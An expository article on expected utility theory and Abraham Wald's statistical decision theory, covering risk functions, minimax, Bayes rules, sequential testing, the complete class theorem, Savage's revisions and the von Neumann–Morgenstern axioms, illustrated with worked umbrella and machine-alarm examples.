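# Wald's statistical decision theory and expected utility as the standard of rational choice in machine learning

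## States, acts, losses and the expected utility rule

Expected utility theory gives a rule for choosing when the results are uncertain. The rule uses a number for how good each possible result would be, called its utility, and a probability for each circumstance that could bring that result about. The rational choice is the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all use this rule as a standard of rationality. Machine learning researchers usually state it as minimizing average loss instead of maximizing average utility.

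Machine-learning researchers often trace the expected utility rule to the statistician Abraham Wald. Bontempi (2023), in *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, credits Wald with postulating that rational behaviour under uncertainty means maximising expected utility. This goes further than the account Manski (2019) gives in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, where Wald compared whole procedures for turning data into decisions, in a framework that allows several ways of choosing among them.

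*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rival theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls expected utility "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality". Instrumental rationality is the choice of suitable means to whatever ends one has. The survey also lists four standing challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The rule therefore defines rational choice only under certain conditions, which raises the questions of what those conditions are and what learning systems do when they don't hold.

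### States, acts and outcomes

The companion survey of expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates every part of the theory with someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. A *state* is a fact that affects the outcome but that the decision maker does not know, here that it will rain or that it will not. An *act* is one of the decision maker's options, here taking the umbrella or leaving it. An act and a state together determine an outcome, so leaving the umbrella on a rainy day means getting wet. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. Each state also has a *probability* between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1.

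The *expected utility* of an act $a$ is its average utility, with each state $s$ weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The rule is to choose an act for which this sum is largest. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and the walker assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry without an umbrella. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

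If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it is now the better act. The rule therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change which act scores highest.

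The formula also uses the same $p(s)$ whichever act one chooses. That is harmless here, because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. When an act influences the state, or is evidence about it, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum.

Someone also has to list the states. "Rain" covers both drizzle and a cloudburst, and the walker might care about the difference. Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes the ideal as a "grand world" problem that specifies everything relevant to the choice, and the tables people use as "small world" simplifications of it. One defence of using a small table is that the decision maker has good reason to think the full one would give the same answer. Thoma also distinguishes using the theory to guide a decision from using it to test one afterwards. An act can pass the test even if nobody calculated anything.

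### From utility to loss

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers mostly use *losses*, where smaller is better. In the simplest convention, a loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so the act with the lowest expected loss has the highest expected utility.

The MIT lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003) describe a second convention, which measures an act's loss by how much worse it does than the best act available in the same state. A correct decision therefore always has a loss of 0. Strictly speaking, this quantity is a *regret*, and mixing the two conventions causes trouble. In an example from *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025), correctly identifying a patient with a disease has a utility of 4, correctly clearing a healthy one has a utility of 1, and either mistake has a utility of 0. The regret is then 4 for missing a sick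 patient, 1 for flagging a healthy one, and 0 for a correct decision. Using regret cannot change which act is best, because all acts in a given state are compared with the same best value.

It can change the totals, though. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticised the cost table for a public dataset of German loan applicants, which assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so Elkan argued that the two entries for refusal must be equal. If the bank has four applicants, one for each combination of its decision and whether the applicant would repay, it ends up 4 worse off. If all four borrow and repay, it ends up 4 better off. The true difference is 8, but the difference calculated from the table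 is 6.

Elkan's complaint about the bookkeeping is right, but for a single applicant the disputed table and a cash-flow table lead to the same decision, which is to refuse when the probability of default exceeds one in six. Losses measured from the best decision in each state can safely be used to choose between acts, but not to compare results across groups with different mixes of states.

### The alarm example

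An alarm that monitors a machine for a dangerous fault is a simple example. The two states are faulty and safe, and the two acts are sounding the alarm and staying silent. The loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a miss and 0 for a correct decision, the same as in the medical table.

| Loss | Machine faulty | Machine safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sound the alarm | 0 | 1 |
| Stay silent | 4 | 0 |

Write $p$ for the probability that the machine is faulty. Sounding the alarm goes wrong only if the machine is safe, so its expected loss is $1 \times (1-p)$. Silence goes wrong only if the machine is faulty, so its expected loss is $4p$. The alarm is the better act when

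$$1 - p < 4p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2$$

At $p = 0.1$ the alarm has an expected loss of 0.9 and silence has 0.4, so the system should stay silent. At $p = 0.3$ the expected losses are 0.7 and 1.2, so the system should sound the alarm. At $p = 0.2$ both are 0.8, so either act is optimal.

The same algebra works when correct decisions have costs of their own (a justified alarm may still stop production for an hour). Let $C_N$ be the extra cost of a false alarm over correct silence, and $C_P$ the extra cost of a miss over a justified alarm. The general threshold is

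$$t = \frac{C_N}{C_N + C_P}$$

and one should act when $p$ is above it. The formula requires both extra costs to be positive. If, say, a false alarm were no worse than correct silence while a miss still cost something, there would be nothing to weigh up, and sounding the alarm every time would be optimal.

Only the ratio of the two extra losses matters, so losses of 10 and 40 would also put the threshold at 0.2. The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. Millard and colleagues note that someone who acts once the probability reaches 0.1 is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not they thought of it in those terms.

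### Why a prediction does not settle a decision

With the predicted probability of a fault fixed at 0.3, the right action depends on the losses. If a miss has a loss of 4 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.2 and the alarm should sound. If both errors have a loss of 1, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the alarm should stay silent. If a false alarm has a loss of 4, perhaps because it means evacuating a hospital, and a miss has a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.8 and the alarm should again stay silent.

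These differences are routine in medicine. Millard and colleagues contrast preventive drugs such as statins with major cancer surgery. In their example, unnecessary treatment with the drugs does fairly little harm, so a low threshold makes sense, but operating on a healthy person does serious harm, so the threshold for surgery should be higher.

Costs can differ from case to case even within one application. Elkan observes that a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's illustrative figures, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the expected utility rule sets the probability of fraud above which the bank should refuse at about 15% for a $100 payment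 and just under 4% for a $1,000 one. If both payments have a 10% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should approve the $100 payment and refuse the $1,000 one.

Calling a case positive whenever its probability passes 0.5 assigns equal loss to false positives and false negatives. Judging a system by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, does the same. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of them, the general machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT.

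*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) gives an invented example in which the more accurate classifier loses money. A factory sorts electronic components into durable and short-lived ones, and a short-lived part does expensive damage in a device that needs a durable one. Classifier A is right 62% of the time and classifier B 75%, and B also scores higher on most of the other popular measures. When each kind of result is weighted by what it earns or costs, the factory gains 3.5 currency units per component with A and loses 3.5 with B. The example was built to make this point, but it doesn't rely on unusual conditions. The two kinds of component are equally common, and B does worse because it makes more of the most expensive mistake.

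### Known, estimated and missing probabilities

So far we have taken $p$ as given. In practice its quality varies a great deal, and the formula works the same way wherever $p$ came from. The formula is also compatible with different views of what a probability is. Some theorists read it as a person's degree of belief, others as an objective chance in the world.

The simplest case is when the probabilities are known. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives the example of European roulette, where a bet on the number 5 wins with probability 1/37. Such cases are rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the only strictly clear ones are textbook idealisations with dice or coins that everyone takes to be fair. In other cases, treating probabilities as known is a simplification, though often a sensible one. If 99% of a million operations on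 similar patients succeeded, the next patient can reasonably act as if the chance of success were 99%.

In most machine learning, a model estimates a probability from data, such as 0.3, and the system uses that estimate in the rule as though it were the true probability. Manski calls the general practice *as-if optimisation*: making the decision that would be best if the estimate were accurate. Suppose that among the machines to which the alarm's model gives a score of 0.3, only 15% turn out to be faulty. Sounding the alarm then has an expected loss of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for staying silent, so the error adds 0.25 to the expected loss per case. If the true figure were 25%, the decision would still be right despite the wrong estimate, because 0.25 and 0.3 lie on the same side of the threshold set by the losses.

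A forecaster may be willing to say only that the probability of a fault lies between 0.1 and 0.4. That range straddles 0.2, so the rule gives no answer. Uncertainty that the decision maker cannot express as a single probability distribution is called *ambiguity*. In extreme cases there may be no probabilities at all, or there may be states that nobody has thought to list, which Stefánsson suggests is likely with a technology such as solar geoengineering.

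Even without probabilities, almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to choose an act if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. This principle often doesn't settle the choice. In the alarm table, for example, neither act beats the other in both columns. Someone who wanted to limit the worst possible loss would always sound the alarm, because the most they could lose is 1 rather than 4, but that is an additional principle, and there are alternatives to it. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, applied five such principles to a choice among company shares under three economic scenarios and got five different rankings, with four different shares ranked first.

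### Two meanings of "risk"

The word "risk" has several technical meanings besides its everyday one. It can mean an unwanted event, the cause of that event, the event's probability, or that probability multiplied by the event's severity. Economists and decision theorists also speak of decisions "under risk" when the probabilities are known, and "under uncertainty" when they are not. Luce and Raiffa used that division in 1957, with certainty as a third category.

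Statistics and machine learning add two more meanings of *risk*, both of them average losses. In Wald's theory, a *decision rule* maps observed data to an act, and its *risk function* gives the rule's average loss over the possible data, computed separately for each state. *Test risk*, in machine learning, is a model's average loss on new cases drawn from the data distribution, so it also averages over the states in the proportions in which they occur.

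Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a sensor reads high, which happens for 90% of faulty machines and 20% of safe ones. The alarm misses 10% of faults, each with a loss of 4, so its risk in the faulty state is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. False alarms have a loss of 1, so its risk in the safe state is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. These two values make up its risk function. If 5% of machines are faulty, its test risk is a single number, 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.21. A disconnected alarm misses every fault, so its risk is 4 in the faulty state and 0 in the safe state. Its test risk is 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, slightly lower than that of the working alarm.

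## What Wald proposed: risk functions, minimax and Bayes rules

Abraham Wald trained as a geometer in Vienna, turned to economic statistics, lost his post when the Nazis took over Austria in 1938, and left for the United States (Schneeweiss, 2005, *Abraham Wald*). Harold Hotelling soon brought him to Columbia University. Wald's *Contributions to the Theory of Statistical Estimation and Testing Hypotheses*, published in 1939, already contained most of his decision theory. He extended it in papers of 1947 and 1949 and in a book, *Statistical Decision Functions*, published in 1950, the year he died in a plane crash in India.

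### A general decision problem

Statisticians in the 1930s worked mainly on estimation, which uses a sample to guess an unknown quantity, and hypothesis testing, which uses a sample to accept or reject a claim. In the leading theory of testing, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson fixed the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis and then minimized the probability of accepting a false one.

Some practical questions fitted neither hypothesis testing nor estimation. Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, gives the case of a manufacturer who takes a sample to find out whether the quality of a product lies below, between or above two limits. This question has three possible answers, while a test allows only two. The manufacturer could estimate the quality and see which range the estimate falls in, but Wald thought this was by no means the best solution. He proposed a broader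 problem that covers all these cases, in which one uses a sample to choose from a list of possible decisions.

The solution to such a problem is a decision rule, which Wald called a "decision function". To compare rules, he introduced a "weight function", now usually called a loss function. He insisted that choosing it is "not a mathematical nor statistical" question, because the seriousness of an error depends on the purpose of the investigation. In industrial production, one can often state the loss from an error in money.

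Write $\theta$ for the state, $\delta$ for the rule, $x$ for the data and $W$ for the loss. When the data can take only separate values, the risk function described earlier is

$$r(\theta,\delta)=\sum_x W(\theta,\delta(x))\,p(x\mid\theta)$$

where $p(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability of seeing $x$ if the state is $\theta$. The formula contains no probability for $\theta$ itself. According to Brown (2000), in *An Essay on Statistical Decision Theory*, this way of calculating as if the state were fixed caused considerable confusion in the theory's early years, and often still does. It doesn't assume that the state really is fixed, or that the statistician will meet a long run of cases in the same state. The point is to find out how a rule performs whatever the truth turns out to be.

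### Four rules for the alarm

In the alarm example from the previous section, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed fault has a loss of 4. Suppose the alarm has a rather poor sensor, whose signal is positive with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.3 if it is safe. With two possible signals and two possible acts, there are four rules that don't involve chance.

| Rule | Risk if safe | Risk if faulty |
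|---|---|---|
| Never sound the alarm | 0 | 4 |
| Always sound it | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the signal | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Oppose the signal | 0.7 | 3.2 |

Someone who follows the signal raises a false alarm in 30% of safe cases, which gives a risk of 0.3 × 1, and misses 20% of faults, which gives a risk of 0.2 × 4. Someone who does the opposite, sounding the alarm only when the signal is negative, raises a false alarm in 70% of safe cases and misses 80% of faults.

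Opposing the signal is worse than following it in both states, so it is dominated. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some state. Wald's first principle was to choose an admissible rule, and he thought there was hardly any argument against it. But he also saw that this principle usually leaves many rules to choose from, and here it leaves three. Never sounding the alarm is best if the machine is safe, always sounding it is best if the machine is faulty, and following the signal is a compromise.

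Allowing randomized rules adds candidates, but the dominated rule is still dominated and none of the other three becomes so. For example, a rule that ignores the sensor and sounds the alarm at random 30% of the time matches the signal-following rule's risk of 0.3 in the safe state, but its risk in the faulty state is 2.8.

### Choosing with a prior

Suppose the decision maker has a prior, and let $\pi$ be its probability that the machine is faulty. Each rule then has a single average risk:

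- never sounding the alarm: $4\pi$
- following the signal: $0.3(1-\pi)+0.8\pi = 0.3+0.5\pi$
- always sounding it: $1-\pi$

A rule with the smallest average risk for a given prior is a *Bayes decision rule* for that prior. The Bayes rule is to never sound the alarm if $\pi$ is below 3/35 (about 0.086), to follow the signal if $\pi$ is between 3/35 and 7/15 (about 0.467), and to always sound the alarm if $\pi$ is above 7/15.

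These boundaries agree with the threshold of 0.2 from the previous section. If $\pi$ is 3/35, Bayes' theorem gives a fault probability of 0.2 after a positive signal. Below 3/35, even a positive signal leaves the probability too low to justify an alarm. If $\pi$ is 7/15, the probability after a negative signal is 0.2, and above 7/15 even a negative signal leaves it too high to justify silence. One can therefore find a Bayes rule either by comparing the average risks of whole rules in advance or by waiting for the signal, updating the probability and choosing the act with the lowest expected loss.

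In the 1942 lectures, Wald called it "very reasonable" to minimise average risk if the statistician can express prior confidence as a probability distribution. But he doubted that anyone could construct such a distribution in a meaningful way, so he preferred a definition of the best rule that did not require one.

### Minimax and the game against Nature

Wald's alternative was *minimax*: find each rule's highest risk in any state, and choose the rule for which this figure is smallest. Of the four alarm rules, following the signal has the lowest worst-case risk, 0.8. A random mixture does better. If the decision maker follows the signal with probability $w$ and otherwise always sounds the alarm, the risks are

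$$\text{safe: } 0.3w+(1-w)=1-0.7w \qquad\qquad \text{faulty: } 0.8w$$

Raising $w$ lowers the risk in the safe state and increases it in the faulty one, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This happens at $w=2/3$, where both risks are 8/15, or about 0.533. The system would then sound the alarm after every positive signal and, with probability 1/3, after a negative one.

No other rule has a lower worst case than the mixture. To see why, suppose the prior probability of a fault is 7/15. Following the signal and always sounding the alarm then both have an average risk of 8/15, and the other two rules have 28/15. A mixture's average risk can't be lower than that of the best rule in it, so every rule has an average risk of at least 8/15 under this prior. A rule's highest risk can't be lower than its average, so no rule has a worst case below 8/15, and the mixture is minimax.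 The prior of 7/15 is called *least favourable* because the lowest attainable average risk is higher under it than under any other prior.

Wald came to see this as a game in which the statistician chooses a rule, Nature chooses the state, and the statistician loses an amount equal to the risk. It has the form of John von Neumann's two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. A prior corresponds to a mixed strategy for Nature, a random choice of state with fixed probabilities. Von Neumann had proved the basic theorem about such games in a 1928 paper. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008) reports disagreement about how much Wald's use of minimax owed to that paper.

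Wald admitted that Nature isn't trying to hurt the statistician, and his defence of minimax was mild. Giocoli (2011) reports in *From Wald to Savage* that the 1950 book calls it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to maximise the risk when its choice is unknown. Wald had given a more practical reason in his 1942 lectures. Under certain conditions the minimax rule has the same risk in every state, as the alarm mixture does, so the statistician knows the exact risk without knowing the true state. Wald compared this with a confidence interval, which has the same probability of covering an unknown quantity whatever its value.

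Because its risk is constant, the minimax mixture has an average loss of 0.533 even if only 5% of machines are faulty, compared with 0.325 for following the signal and 0.2 for never sounding the alarm. A decision maker who knows the 5% figure has no reason to accept the higher loss. The choice is harder for one who has only a vague idea that faults are rare. Robbins (1951), in *Statistical decision functions*, a review of Wald's book of the same title, thought that most statisticians were in this position, with some feeling for which states are likely but no definite prior.

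Robbins illustrated the problem by estimating a proportion $\theta$ from $N$ independent trials under squared-error loss. The usual estimate, the share of successes in the sample, has risk $\theta(1-\theta)/N$. The minimax estimate has a constant risk of $1/[4(1+\sqrt N)^2]$. Robbins wrote that for large $N$ the ratio of the first risk to the second is near zero except in a small interval around $\theta=1/2$. This is too strong, because the ratio approaches $4\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0.84 at $\theta=0.3$ and 0.36 at $\theta=0.1$. His objection still holds, because with 10,000 trials the minimax estimate has lower risk only for proportions between about 0.43 and 0.57, where the reduction is at most 2%. At a proportion of 0.1, its risk is 2.7 times that of the usual estimate.

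The minimax estimate in this example is also a Bayes rule, for an odd prior. Using this prior is equivalent to adding $\sqrt N$ imaginary trials, half of them successes, to the $N$ real ones. That means 10 imaginary trials when $N$ is 100, and 100 when $N$ is 10,000. Planning to collect more data shouldn't make anyone's opinion about a proportion firmer, so it is hard to read this prior as a description of what anyone believes.

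### Sequential testing and the cost of observation

Wald's 1939 theory took the sample size as given, but a wartime problem led him to drop that restriction. According to Giocoli, in early 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that tests of naval shells used far too many rounds, when an experienced officer could often see the result after a few hundred. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman suspected that a test that could stop early would need fewer observations, on average, to reach equally reliable conclusions. Wald devised such a test that April, but the authorities kept it secret until he could publish it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

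After each observation, the test computes the ratio of the probabilities of the data so far under the two hypotheses, and it stops once this ratio is high enough or low enough. If the alarm's sensor readings are independent given the state of the machine, each positive reading multiplies the ratio of "faulty" to "safe" by 0.8/0.3, and each negative one multiplies it by 0.2/0.7. If the operator will accept a 10% chance of each kind of error, Wald's approximate limits are 9 and 1/9. Three positive readings in a row are then enough to declare a fault, and two negative ones in a row are enough to declare the machine safe. After one of each, the operator takes another reading.

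When the statistician can decide when to stop observing, the risk must include the cost of the observations, so Wald's 1950 book adds their expected cost to the expected loss from the final decision. If one sensor reading costs 0.1, following the signal has risks of 0.4 and 0.9 instead of 0.3 and 0.8, while the two rules that ignore the sensor keep their old risks. If 20% of machines are faulty, the reading is worth its cost because it reduces the average risk from 0.8 to 0.5. If 5% are faulty, the operator shouldn't act on a single reading even if it is free, since a positive result would raise the probability of a fault only to about 12%.

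### The complete class theorem

Wald had doubts about priors, yet his best-known theorem is about Bayes rules. It uses the concept of a *complete class*, a set of rules that contains a better rule for every rule outside it. As in the definition of admissibility, one rule is better than another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Restricting the search to a complete class therefore never requires accepting a higher risk in any state.

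Wald proved a general version of the complete class theorem in 1947. The simplest version applies when the number of states is finite. It assumes that the decision maker may randomise, that risks are bounded below, and that the set of attainable risks includes its lower boundary, so that rules can reach the best risks and not merely approach them. Under these conditions the Bayes rules form a complete class, so every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.

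A plot of the alarm example shows why. Each rule is a point, with its risk in the safe state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the faulty state on the vertical one. Random mixtures of rules fill in the area between the points, so the attainable risks form a solid shape without dents. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this shape, because no attainable point has lower risk in one state without higher risk in the other. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge so that the whole shape lies on one side. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two states, and these weights, scaled to add to 1, are a prior for which the rule is Bayes.

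The admissible rules lie on two line segments, one from "never" to "follow" and the other from "follow" to "always". From "follow" to "always", the risk in the faulty state falls by 0.8 and the risk in the safe state rises by 0.7. These changes balance only when the weights on faulty and safe are in the ratio 7 to 8, which is the least favourable prior found above.

The converse of the theorem is false, since a Bayes rule need not be admissible. Suppose the alarm operator has a third act, leaving a note that asks for an inspection, with a loss of 0 if the machine is safe and 2 if it is faulty. To someone certain that the machine is safe, silence and the note have the same expected loss, so silence is a Bayes act. But the note dominates silence, because it does equally well if the machine is safe and better if it is faulty. Silence can still be a Bayes act because the prior gives the faulty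 state a probability of zero. With finitely many states and finite risks, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state positive probability, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) sets out.

Many statistical problems have infinitely many states, and these need further conditions. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) describes the classical assumptions as strong requirements of compactness and continuity. Compactness, roughly, rules out states that run off to infinity or approach a limit that isn't itself a possible state. Even an ordinary problem can violate it, such as Wald's example in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) of normal distributions whose spread is known but whose mean could be any number. Confining the mean to a bounded range usually restores compactness. Wald thought this restriction might be harmless in applications, but he wanted to avoid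 it in the theory. The 1949 paper derives the main results from considerably weaker conditions.

Without compactness, the Bayes rules generally do not form a complete class, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains. For example, the sample average is an admissible estimate of a single normal mean under squared error, but it is not a Bayes rule for any prior probability distribution over the real numbers. It is the limit of the Bayes rules for wider and wider priors. Wald handled such cases by enlarging the class to include either limits of Bayes rules or rules that are "Bayes in the wide sense", whose average risk comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible for suitably chosen priors.

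The theorem does not require the prior that fits a rule to be true, or the person who uses the rule to believe it. Someone who adopts the minimax mixture for the alarm acts like someone who thinks the probability of a fault is 7/15, whether faults are common or very rare. A single rule can also fit a wide range of priors. Following the signal is a Bayes rule for any probability of a fault between 3/35 and 7/15, so watching someone follow it reveals little about how likely they think a fault is.

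The theorem implies that some Bayes rule is better than opposing the signal, and following the signal is one such rule. It doesn't imply that every Bayes rule is better than every non-Bayes rule. Never sounding the alarm is a Bayes rule, yet its risk in the faulty state is 4, higher than the 3.2 for opposing the signal, which isn't a Bayes rule.

The theorem doesn't settle which admissible rule to choose. Robbins considered it the most interesting part of the book for readers who didn't care for minimax, but pointed out that even the smallest sufficient class would usually be too large to give an experimenter. Half a century later, Brown wrote that the general theory of complete classes had proved far less broadly useful than people might have expected. Wald's practice of checking a rule's risk across possible states has lasted better. Brown describes a "figurative marriage of Bayes and Wald",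 in which statisticians use a prior to generate a plausible rule and then study its risk function by simulation or calculation.

### Did Wald make expected utility the standard?

Bontempi credits Wald with the expected utility rule and writes that his 1949 paper "axiomatises the decision problem". This is partly right, because Wald attached a numerical loss to each decision in each state and judged rules by expected loss. In his 1950 book, Wald also accepts that if a prior exists and the statistician knows it, the rule with the lowest average risk may be considered optimal. A system built to minimise average loss using known fault frequencies follows Wald's advice for that case.

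Wald's risk function does not average over the states. Averaging over them requires a prior, which Wald regarded as optional. According to Giocoli, the 1939 paper introduces a hypothetical distribution over states because it helps in proving theorems and calculating solutions. Wald said more bluntly in a 1950 address that he used priors "merely as mathematical tools" and did not assume that one actually existed. He suggested minimax where no prior was known, and Schneeweiss even calls minimax solutions the ultimate goal of the theory.

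The word "axiomatises" is also misleading. In the abstract of the 1949 paper, Wald discusses assumptions about the possible distributions, the loss function and the cost of experiments, and presents the existence of minimax solutions under rather weak conditions as one of the new results. These assumptions are conditions for proving theorems, not principles about which preferences a rational person may have, and Wald did not derive the expected utility rule from them. Bontempi's argument that badly estimated utilities can ruin decisions doesn't depend on this history, but it would be more accurate to credit Wald with the framework of losses, rules and risk functions, and to cite other sources for the claim that a rational person must have a prior and maximise expected utility.

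### From Wald to Savage

Much of that claim's later influence goes back to Leonard Savage, who had worked alongside Wald in Columbia's wartime Statistical Research Group. Savage reviewed the 1950 book in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Giocoli shows how the review changed the subject's vocabulary, replacing Wald's probability distributions and parameter spaces with acts, their consequences, and unknown facts called states of the world. These terms made a statistical problem look like any other decision, and Savage's first example was whether to carry an umbrella.

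The review also criticised Wald's version of minimax for failing to separate avoidable from unavoidable loss. Suppose a fault does 5 units of damage that no alarm can prevent. The losses in the faulty state become 5 with an alarm and 9 without, and those in the safe state stay at 1 and 0. Always sounding the alarm now has risks of 1 and 5, and following the signal has risks of 0.3 and 5.8. The worst case is always in the faulty state, so minimax requires the alarm to sound every time, however accurate the sensor is, as long as it sometimes misses a fault. The unavoidable damage is the same whatever anyone does, yet it makes the sensor's evidence irrelevant to the minimax choice. Savage thought this version had no serious justification, and applied minimax to regret instead.

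Savage defended minimax for groups. He held that a single person always has some opinion about which states are likely, and so never needs the rule. A committee whose members disagree has no common prior, so it could use minimax as a compromise that keeps the "greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" as small as possible. Minimax would then be a way of settling disagreements rather than a response to complete ignorance.

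Savage's book *The Foundations of Statistics* followed in 1954. Its first part derives both personal probabilities and the expected utility rule from axioms about preferences. Personal probability, an idea Savage took largely from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, measures how confident a particular person is that something is true. The second part was supposed to complete Wald's project by using minimax to justify the standard methods of statistics. Giocoli calls that part a fiasco, and by 1961 Savage himself was describing the minimax theory of statistics as "an acknowledged failure".

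In the preface to the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) presented the personal approach as a natural late development of Neyman and Pearson's ideas, reached through admissibility. He added that words such as "inexorably" were not "meant with mathematical finality". The caution was warranted because the complete class theorem can lead a statistician to Bayes rules without giving any reason to believe their priors. Savage relied on the axioms in the first part of his book for that reason to believe them.

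## The axioms that justify maximising expected utility

The simplest argument for maximising expected utility is that it works well in the long run. If a gambler repeats the same bet many times and the results are independent, the average gain is very likely to be close to the bet's expected value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument offers little support for maximising expected utility in choices people make only once or twice, such as which career to follow. It also fails when one trial affects the next, as when a course of antibiotics leaves resistant bacteria behind.

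Axiomatic arguments list conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet, then prove that anyone whose preferences meet them ranks options by expected utility. These arguments don't rely on repetition. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave one in 1944 for gambles with known probabilities, and Savage gave one in 1954 that doesn't assume any probabilities.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

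Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible prize with a known probability, and a prize may itself be another lottery. Their theorem assumes four axioms about these preferences.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, which rules out having no view. *Transitivity* requires that someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z.

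*Independence* is the axiom that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y when the alternative prize is the same. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, and will get water if a coin lands tails. They should still prefer tea to coffee as the prize for heads, because they will never get the water together with either drink.

*Continuity* says that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse. Denœux explains that this excludes prizes so bad that no chance of something very good could make up for them. Someone who prefers $10 to $5, and $5 to death, must therefore accept some tiny chance of death for the extra $5. People do much the same when they cross a busy road to reach a cheaper shop, even if the trade sounds monstrous.

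The theorem says that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that, for any two lotteries $P$ and $Q$ that give prize $c_i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$,

$$P \text{ is at least as good as } Q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_i p_i\,u(c_i) \ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\,u(c_i)$$

The proof builds the utility scale from the preferences. In the umbrella example, the walker's best outcome is to stay dry without an umbrella, and the worst is to get wet. The proof assigns these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. The axioms imply that, for some probability $k$, the walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and a lottery with probability $k$ of the best outcome and $1-k$ of the worst. The utility of carrying the umbrella is then $k$.

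Each prize $c_i$ is as good as some chance $u(c_i)$ of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. Independence lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its equivalent chance, which turns the whole lottery into a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is $\sum_i p_i\,u(c_i)$, the expected utility, and a bigger chance of the best outcome is always better.

The two sets of utilities in the umbrella example rank the outcomes alike but lead to different decisions because they imply different thresholds for the chance of dry weather. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, the walker needs at least a 1/2 chance of dry weather to leave the umbrella at home. With 2, 4 and 8, a chance of (4 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 1/3 is enough. The actual chance is 0.4, so the walker takes the umbrella under the first set and leaves it at home under the second.

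Any two numbers could replace 0 and 1 as the utilities of the worst and best outcomes, provided the best outcome gets the larger number. These two numbers fix the utilities of everything in between. Utility is therefore unique up to scale and origin, so the only other utility functions that represent the same preferences have the form $au+b$ with $a$ positive.

The theorem doesn't require anyone to maximise expected money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper should not. The axioms allow the pauper's caution because they let each extra ducat add less utility than the one before.

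### How Savage derived probabilities

The operator of the alarm is not given a probability that the machine is faulty. Jansen and Rodemann (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information* that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from given probabilities, while de Finetti derived probabilities from given utilities. Savage derived both from preferences between acts.

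Savage determined which of two events someone thinks is more likely by asking which they would rather bet on for the same prize. An engineer who would rather win $100 if the machine is faulty than $100 if it rains tomorrow considers a fault more likely than rain.

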